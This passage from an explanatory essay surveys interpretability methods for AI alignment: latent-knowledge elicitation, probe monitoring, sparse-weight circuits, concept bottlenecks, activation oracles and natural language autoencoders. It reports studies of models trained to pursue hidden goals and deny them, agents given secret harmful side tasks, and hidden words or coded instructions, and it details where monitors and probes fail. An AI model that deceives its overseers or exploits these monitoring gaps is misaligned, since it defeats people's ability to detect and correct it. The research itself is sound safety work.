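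This is encouraging for eliciting latent knowledge. The same denial can be a lie from one model and true from another, so a probe that only imitated a person reading the transcript should have done little better than guessing. However, the larger probes did no better than a much simpler method, which asks the model whether it answered truthfully and compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The median AUROC was 0.908 for the most flexible probe and 0.913 for the simple method. Hollinsworth and colleagues also kept only lies that a monitor could recognize from the model's written reasoning, so the test may have left out knowledge that is harder to reach.

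A different approach is to train the model to give better answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tells the model during training how reliable its evaluator is, in the hope that the model will, when asked, answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. This avoids having to locate the knowledge in the network, but people still can't check the answers in the cases that matter most.

### Alignment by default

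Some plans don't require anyone to read the network. In his 2020 post *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth puts the chance that ordinary progress in deep learning will produce aligned AI at about 10 percent. In his scenario, a network trained to predict the world would learn a concept of human values, because those values affect so much of what happens. Further training on examples of good and bad behaviour would then lead the network to use that concept, since this would be an easy way to score well.

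This plan needs a strong form of convergence. Wentworth later said he was fairly confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but less sure about human values as a whole. If the network has no such concept, training will favour whatever else fits the examples.

Even if a network has the right concept, training may not select it. Suppose people mislabel 5 percent of the examples. If their errors are random, a network that uses the right concept and one that models the labellers both agree with about 95 percent of the labels. But if people always make the same mistake, such as approving confident wrong answers, a network that models them can agree with all the labels. This is the same problem as the choice between the direct translator and the human simulator. One commenter argued that choosing training data to avoid it would amount to solving the problem of eliciting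 latent knowledge.

Convergence also doesn't prevent a system from learning what people value and using that knowledge only to appear aligned, without making those values its goal. Alignment by default could succeed without extraction, but nobody could confirm its success from behaviour alone.

### Microscope AI

Microscope AI involves the opposite tradeoff. The idea comes from Chris Olah, and a colleague describes it in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. People would train a network to predict data but never let it act. They would study its internals to learn what it had discovered, and use that knowledge to make their own decisions. The essay contrasts Google Translate, which gives people translations, with a tool that would let them see all the linguistic knowledge inside Google Translate.

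This plan can tolerate concepts that are new to people, and such concepts are much of the point. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of AlphaFold, a system whose grasp of protein shapes is far beyond any person's. Olah expects concepts to become clearer as networks approach human ability, then to stay clear but become increasingly alien beyond it. People could still use an alien concept if they could learn it.

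Extraction, however, is essential, because people want the concepts the network has learned rather than its outputs. It's also harder than in the other plans, because nobody can label examples of a concept they don't have. Researchers would have to rely on methods that don't need labels, such as sparse autoencoders, which often find different features on different runs. But they can test a discovery against the world. If a direction in a network seems to predict which proteins bind to each other, a laboratory can check, and the discovery is useful even if the network never uses that direction. Learning how the network reasons from one fact to another would require the higher levels of evidence.

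The essay also reports that Olah doubts microscopes can compete with AI agents that act directly, so he puts more weight on other uses of interpretability, such as finding problems before a system goes into use.

### Monitoring with probes

Monitoring is the only one of these plans in regular use. A developer names a property in advance, such as a request for help with a cyberattack, and trains a probe to detect it. This requires accessibility, but not a full inventory of the network's features or proof that the network uses the property. If the network represents neither the property nor something that reliably accompanies it, a probe will detect little, and developers will have to rely on what the system writes and does.

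Probes need little extra computation because the network has already computed the activations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect cyberattack requests. The probes had error rates similar to those of a prompted language model and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Errors seemed to fall further when a language model handled the 8 percent of cases with the least certain probe scores. Google has since deployed probes of this kind in Gemini.

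The probes were weakest when the type of input changed. Those trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, partly because a brief harmful passage has little effect on a score averaged over a long text. Taking the highest score instead of the average helped, but the new probes did little to stop attackers who kept adapting their prompts.

Probes for deception have a less certain record. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their linear probes caught at least 96 percent of deceptive responses while flagging 1 percent of honest ones. Cooney and colleagues found an error in how the released code set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2 percent. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that different kinds of deception need different probes, so developers do better if they know which kind to expect.

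AUROC can also make a probe look better than it is. Suppose every lie scores higher than 98 percent of honest answers and lower than the other 2 percent. The AUROC is 0.98, but with a threshold that flags only 1 percent of honest answers, the probe catches no lies. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a similar drop. A probe for false statements by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8 percent of the deceptive runs when it flagged 2 percent of neutral turns, but only 18.9 percent when it flagged 1 percent. In a system that handles a million honest turns a day, even the stricter threshold would produce 10,000 false alarms a day.

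The strongest results so far come from Hollinsworth and colleagues, who monitored AI agents secretly instructed to carry out a harmful side task. On one set of tests, their best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agents' actions. When both flagged 1 percent of harmless steps, the best probe caught more harmful steps for each of the three largest models.

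One of their tests exposed a more basic limit. They trained a model to recommend a particular cloud provider to business customers and deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. When the model denied the goal in conversations with business customers, a probe caught 94 percent of the lies while flagging 2 percent of honest denials. The probe caught only 2 percent of the same denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the model may not represent itself as having the goal in those conversations. If so, the probe was reading the model correctly, but a developer who tested only the free version would have missed the goal.

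Convergence between networks could make monitoring easier when a developer has no labelled data for a new model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) uses shared reference examples, called anchors, to transfer probes from one model to another. It also tests whether anchors help when the data changes but the model stays the same. Anchors raised AUROC from 0.630 to 0.753 when the data changed from one set of maths problems to another, but on average made almost no difference for probes that detect harmful content.

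How reliable a probe must be depends on what people want to conclude from it. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a *weak hope*, that lie detectors will be one useful source of evidence among several, from a *strong hope*, that they will justify claims such as "there is at least a 95 percent chance that this model does not believe it has a harmful goal". The weak hope looks realistic, since a probe can be useful even if it detects something that merely accompanies lying. The strong hope requires evidence that a belief is absent, and a probe's failure to detect the belief doesn't provide that evidence.

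### The requirements compared

| Plan | What the network must share with people | Who must read it | Level of claim needed | If the concept isn't shared | If extraction fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retargeting the search | The concept chosen as the goal | Researchers, who must also rewrite the goal | Identification, causal deployment and mechanistic faithfulness | There is no suitable target | The system may pursue the wrong goal |
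| Eliciting latent knowledge | Knowledge that can be translated into human concepts | A trained reporter | Accessibility, even in cases that people can't label | Honest translation may be too complex for training to find | Hidden tampering goes unreported |
| Alignment by default | A concept of what people value | Nobody | None | Training favours a substitute | The plan may still work, but nobody can confirm it |
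| Microscope AI | Nothing in advance, but people must be able to learn the concept | Researchers | Identification, and higher levels to learn how the network reasons | People have to learn a new concept | People learn nothing from the network |
| Monitoring with probes | The named property, or something that reliably accompanies it | An automated probe | Accessibility on the inputs met in use | The probe misses the property | Developers have to rely on the system's words and actions |

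## Can a network be made readable instead of being decoded afterwards?

Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for being readable, so researchers have to search for its abstractions afterwards. Developers can try to avoid this search by constraining training so that abstractions end up in known places. Alternatively, they can train another model to describe the network's activations in words.

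### Fixing the basis with sparse weights

A rotation preserves the information in a layer, but it usually changes how many nonzero weights the layer needs. Suppose the gear networks from the first section receive one reading for speed and one for temperature. Network A needs two nonzero weights, one to copy each reading to its own neuron. Network B needs four, because each of its two neurons mixes both readings. A limit on nonzero weights would therefore favour A.

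In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI applied such a limit to small language models trained on Python code. After every training update, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually tightened the limit until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model, called a circuit, that could still do the task when they froze everything else at its average activation. They measured a circuit's size by counting its nonzero weights. Circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well, and deleting the sparse models' circuits severely damaged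 performance on the tasks.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies its type from the second.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. Long lists did cause this error, both in the model they studied and in dense models of similar ability. This result comes close to showing mechanistic faithfulness, the highest of the six levels of claim, although they tested the prediction by changing the input rather than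 the network's internals.

Some small circuits are weaker evidence. A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed the main results but also presented evidence that the circuits differ from the model's true computations. This can happen because the search favours circuits that do the task with few parts, even if the whole model does it differently. However, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

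### From sparse models to ordinary ones

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability. One of the builders calls this "a terrible cost" in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, but accepts it because it makes the circuits so clean. Barez and colleagues report that keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still difficult. Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to build a frontier model this way.

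The hope is instead to learn about ordinary networks by studying sparse ones. One proposal is to train sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 and catalogue their circuits, in case dense networks contain the same ones. This relies on sparse and dense networks learning similar circuits, and their shared weakness on long lists is some evidence that they do.

The other proposal is to train a sparse model alongside a particular dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at every layer. Changing the quotation type in the sparse model and translating that change made the dense model much more likely to write a single quotation mark. An edit for a different task had a weaker effect. Both tests used models with only four layers. Each bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder, so another training run might produce a different translation.

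Ordinary neurons may also be more useful than researchers had assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in a language model's feed-forward layers are as sparse a basis as the features from sparse autoencoders.

### Slots for named concepts

Sparse weights tend to keep a network's concepts separate, but people still have to work out what each neuron means. A concept bottleneck avoids this step by training particular parts of the network to represent concepts that people have named in advance.

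The largest example here is Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs, which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and trained an annotator to label over a trillion tokens of text with them. Just before its output, the model has a module with a direction for each concept. The score of any output token y is then exactly

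score(y) = φ₁(y) + φ₂(y) + … + ρ(y),

where φᵢ(y) is the contribution of concept i and ρ(y) is the part that no concept accounts for.

This approach carries a far smaller penalty than sparse weights. Steerling-8B scores within about 10 percent of the average of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller experiments, the penalty from the concept module didn't grow with scale, and larger models predicted the concepts more accurately.

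Madsen and colleagues argue that explanations found after training are partly arbitrary, because equally good networks can give contradictory ones. Their method gives every training run the same list of concepts, so the runs don't have to arrive at the same concepts on their own. But the same label can still stand for different information in different runs. In their example, a slot for "sports" also carries information about gender.

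Suppose the slot's value is 1.0 for texts about men's sport, 1.2 for texts about women's sport and 0 for texts about other topics. A threshold of 0.5 detects sport perfectly. Now suppose the slot adds ten times its value to the score of "she" relative to "he", and the rest of the model subtracts 11 from that score in sports texts.

| Text | Value of "sports" slot | Score of "she" minus score of "he" |
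|---|---|---|
| Men's sport | 1.0 | −1 |
| Women's sport | 1.2 | +1 |

The slot determines the pronoun. The formula gives the slot's contribution correctly, but someone who saw only the label "sports" would misunderstand why the model wrote "she". According to *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), several studies have found that concept bottlenecks can pass on information their concepts are not supposed to carry.

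Madsen and colleagues therefore treat the accuracy of a label and the accuracy of a contribution as separate requirements. They also say that their guarantee covers specific questions about the output and doesn't make the whole model understandable. For example, the formula doesn't show how the earlier layers determined which concepts were present. The labels also describe texts, so a slot for a concept such as deception would probably learn to recognize deceptive passages rather than the model's own intent to deceive.

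Any list of concepts will also be incomplete. Some designs add an unlabelled channel for everything else, and *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes training that removes information about the named concepts from this channel. Unnamed concepts can still pass through it, and finding them requires decoding the channel afterwards.

### Training a model to answer questions about activations

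An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made each oracle by further training a copy of the model they wanted to study. They inserted activations into the oracle's prompt in place of ordinary words, then added a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"

They used about a million training examples of three kinds:

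- questions about instructions the model had received, such as to act like a pirate
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true
- requests to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the ones the activations came from.

They then tested the oracles on models that held information an auditor might want to find.

| What the oracle had to find | Oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
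| A secret word that the model hints at but never says | 21% | 4% for the best earlier interpretability method |
| A coded instruction that the model follows but never reveals | 59% | 52% for the best earlier interpretability method |
| Facts about invented people, given only a name | About 14% | About 5% for an oracle without training |

The last row is for open models. With Claude Haiku 3.5, the oracle found 35 percent of the facts.

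The secret words and invented facts are good tests because they don't appear in the input and the oracle can't have learned them in training. Karvonen and colleagues trained it on the original model, before that model learned the words and facts. If the oracle does better than chance, it must be getting some information from the activations. But its accuracy is low, and the researchers warn that it often answers even when it is only guessing.

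### A reading or a plausible guess?

On many other questions, an oracle could reconstruct the input text from the activations and answer from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this with questions such as which currency a country uses. A model trained to read Llama 3's activations answered correctly 64 percent of the time on average, as did Llama 3 when given only the text. When the researchers gave the reader different knowledge from the model it was reading, the reader often answered from its own.

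A stricter test keeps the text the same and changes only the model's internal state. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* collected 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that a model wrote while solving problems. Each phrase could come from a problem with all the necessary information or from one with some missing. The oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases, and it never identified what was missing. It did better with a model steered slightly towards talking like a pirate, where it detected the steering before the text visibly changed.

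*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, including Karvonen, 2026) replies that some tests understate what the oracles can do, because some oracles tend to answer "No" whatever the question. On one test of whether a model was flattering the user, the original oracle was right only half the time, but the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" had an AUROC of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance.

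They also improved the training by having a language model split another model's reasoning into two parts and write questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. Together with other changes, this raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance.

Repeating a question can also help filter out guesses. In Bauer and colleagues' version of the secret-word test, the oracle was right 46.6 percent of the time. When they kept only the cases where at least 8 of 10 answers agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3 percent, but only 19.4 percent of cases were left. Checking for agreement won't catch a mistake the oracle makes every time. Bauer and colleagues also say even the improved oracles often make things up.

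Another problem is that auditors don't always have an earlier version of a model without the unwanted behaviour, so they may have to make the oracle from the model that contains the hidden information. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that an oracle made from a copy of such a model rarely recovers that model's own hidden word.

### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activations

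Oracles learn from questions with known answers, which limits what researchers can teach them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use a method that doesn't need these answers. One model, the verbalizer V, describes an activation vector h in words. Another, the reconstructor R, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training minimizes the average of

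‖h − R(V(h))‖².

Both models start as copies of the model being studied and train first on summaries of the text, because otherwise the verbalizer produces nonsense. After training, the reconstructions explain 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations.

The descriptions helped the researchers find out why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. They mentioned Russian well before the answers began, which led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. The researchers argue that such unprompted observations are stronger evidence than an oracle's answers, because a question about Russian would already suggest what to say.

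The researchers also tested a description by editing it. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the activations. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

However, the reconstructor can also rebuild the activations well from a false description. In one case, the verbalizer wrongly claimed that a passage about Korean historical records mentioned a particular source. The claim is still about Korean history, so the reconstructor can use it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured this weakness by changing one true claim in a description to a false one. This increased the reconstruction error by only 0.06 degrees, compared with 23.86 degrees for a description of a different activation. We therefore can't tell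 from a good reconstruction whether we have something like the direct translator or the human simulator from the previous section.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise trusting broad themes more than details, looking for claims that recur across neighbouring words, and confirming important findings by other methods. For example, the descriptions often suggested that Opus 4.6 knew it was being tested when it hadn't said so. Nobody can observe what the model believed, so as a check the researchers made the test prompts more realistic, and such descriptions generally became less common.

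Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked the language model Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. It was usually more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the essays. A stronger model was even more accurate with the essays alone, so the descriptions revealed information that was in the essays but that Qwen couldn't report from them.

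Bazzani and Mossing also rewarded true claims near the end of training, which made the descriptions more accurate. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Only claims about the text can be checked this way, so the improvement may not extend to claims about what the model is thinking. Longer training also made the descriptions less informative on some tests, even as the reconstructions improved.

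In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) changed the goal of descriptions of activations to distinguishing between whole distributions of possible activations. This kept the descriptions useful while slowing the growth of unsupported details. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) instead trains the model under study to make its activations easier to decode.

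All of these readers also depend on concepts that words can express. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely worsened the reconstructions, which suggests that the verbalizer wasn't using a hidden code. But 20 to 40 percent of the variance remained unexplained. Some of it may only be lost precision and some may belong to concepts people have no words for, but the two can't be separated using the reconstruction error.
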